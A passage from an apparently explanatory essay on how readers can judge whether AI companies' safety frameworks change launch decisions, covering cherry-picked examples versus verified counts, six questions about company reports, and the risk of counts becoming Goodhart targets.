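| The company's best example from 20 reviews | 61% |
| The company's best example from 100 reviews | 50% |
| A change in a randomly chosen review | 80% |
| Company A's verified count | 93% |
| Company B's verified count | 5% |

Almost any company that has done 100 reviews will have an example to show, so its best one provides almost no evidence. The largest developers make the most decisions, so a single ordinary example from them should impress readers least.

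The percentages depend on the assumptions, and they overstate how confident a reader can be about real companies. Frameworks come in more than two kinds, nobody knows the true rates, and one cautious executive may affect many reviews at once. But as long as a strong framework changes plans more often than a weak one, a chosen example is always weaker evidence than the same example picked at random from several reviews.

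Anecdotes are generally weak evidence, but one about an unusually costly decision can be strong. Suppose that a company abandons a finished model in 2% of reviews under a strong framework and in 0.1% under a weak one. Over 20 reviews, the chance of at least one abandoned model is about 33% under the strong framework and 2% under the weak one. One abandoned model would then raise the probability that the framework is strong to 94%, about as much as Company A's whole count would. This works only if the framework caused the decision, and a company may abandon a model for many other reasons.

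A count is also more informative if it is verified, which an evaluator can do by sampling the company's records. If one in three companies with weak frameworks would publish a flattering count whatever had happened, no unverified count could raise the probability above 75%.

### Six questions for a reader

Few companies publish a count, but readers can still look for the gaps that would make an account misleading.

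1. How many decisions did the company choose from? Without a total, the case may be the only good one. The Next Web's report on Anthropic's missing filters includes a total, 133 million exchanges, so readers can judge the scale of the failure. A fixed period also helps. METR limited its study of four companies to February 16 to March 16, 2026, which makes it harder to include only convenient weeks.

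2. What did the decision cost? A company that names a delay, lost sales or a cancelled feature has described something that a weak framework would produce less often. If it says only that it "took additional time", it may have changed nothing that anyone wanted to keep.

3. When did safety lose? In the example above, even a strong framework would produce at least one exemption or overruled objection in about 88% of years. If a company reports several victories for its framework and no defeats, it has more likely left some out than had none. An account of a justified exemption can be as informative as an account of a delay.

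4. Who decided? A role is enough, as long as readers can tell whether the person who wanted the launch also judged the risk. In a comparison of policies from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic named its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Meta referred to a leadership team without making clear who belonged to it. Google DeepMind had named three councils in its second framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the third mentions only an "appropriate governance function".

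5. Does every gap have an explanation? The contents page of Anthropic's February risk report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", without its subject. Unmarked gaps are harder to notice. METR found no redactions to review in the section on automated research, although much of the evidence behind that section was private.

6. What happened afterwards? Readers should return to see whether a repair worked, whether a temporary exemption ended, and whether the company corrected its mistakes. Anthropic wrote in February that future risk reports would cover key decisions since the previous one, and readers can check whether later editions do so. An admission also needs consequences. thezvi complained that the August report conceded versions of his objections at several points but didn't alter its conclusions.

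The longer public account of the invented launch answers most of these questions, but it doesn't say how many other decisions the company reviewed or when safety lost. The company could add:

> This was one of 20 decisions we reviewed under our framework this year. The framework delayed or changed four of them. We granted two exemptions, and an executive overruled one safety objection. Nothing changed in the other 13. An outside reviewer has checked these numbers against our records.

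These five sentences reveal nothing about the classifier, and readers would learn more about the framework from them than from any further detail of the launch. The company might have to wait until the end of the year to publish them.

### When counts become targets

The main objection to publishing counts is that people would try to improve the numbers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. If outsiders praise delays, more teams might propose reckless plans for the framework to correct. If outsiders criticise overruled objections, an executive could relabel them as exemptions or let staff know that objections are unwelcome.

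A company could also change the total number of reviews. Company A's framework changed four of 20 plans, a rate of 20%. If critics accused the company of being too slow, it could add 80 trivial reviews and report a rate of 4% without changing its important decisions.

Honest executives who know that the public will see every overruled objection might also behave differently, accepting a bad objection to avoid embarrassment. Stelling and colleagues mention a related argument, that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, and Karnofsky described feeling such pressure under Anthropic's old policy.

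Companies can limit these problems by defining what counts as a review, a delay or an exemption before the year starts, and by keeping the numbers out of decisions about bonuses and promotions. An evaluator who read ten of the 100 padded reviews, chosen at random, would on average find eight trivial ones, and could say so publicly. Publishing a one-sentence explanation with each overruled objection would make it easier for an executive to reject a bad objection.

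It also helps that no number of delays is clearly good, just as no number of aviation safety reports is. A high number of delays could mean that a framework is strict or that teams plan badly, so a company that sets a goal of five delays a year has misunderstood the purpose of counting them.

Some distortion would remain, particularly in how staff describe borderline cases. But companies that publish only examples already have an incentive to choose flattering ones, and readers cannot see how many they rejected. Scores for policy texts have a similar weakness. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. A verified count is harder to improve through wording alone, because each entry needs a dated record that an evaluator can read.

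Readers should use counts to decide what to investigate, not as a score. If a company's exemptions rose from two to nine in a year, the framework might have weakened, or the company might have launched more products. An evaluator could find out which by reading the nine records.
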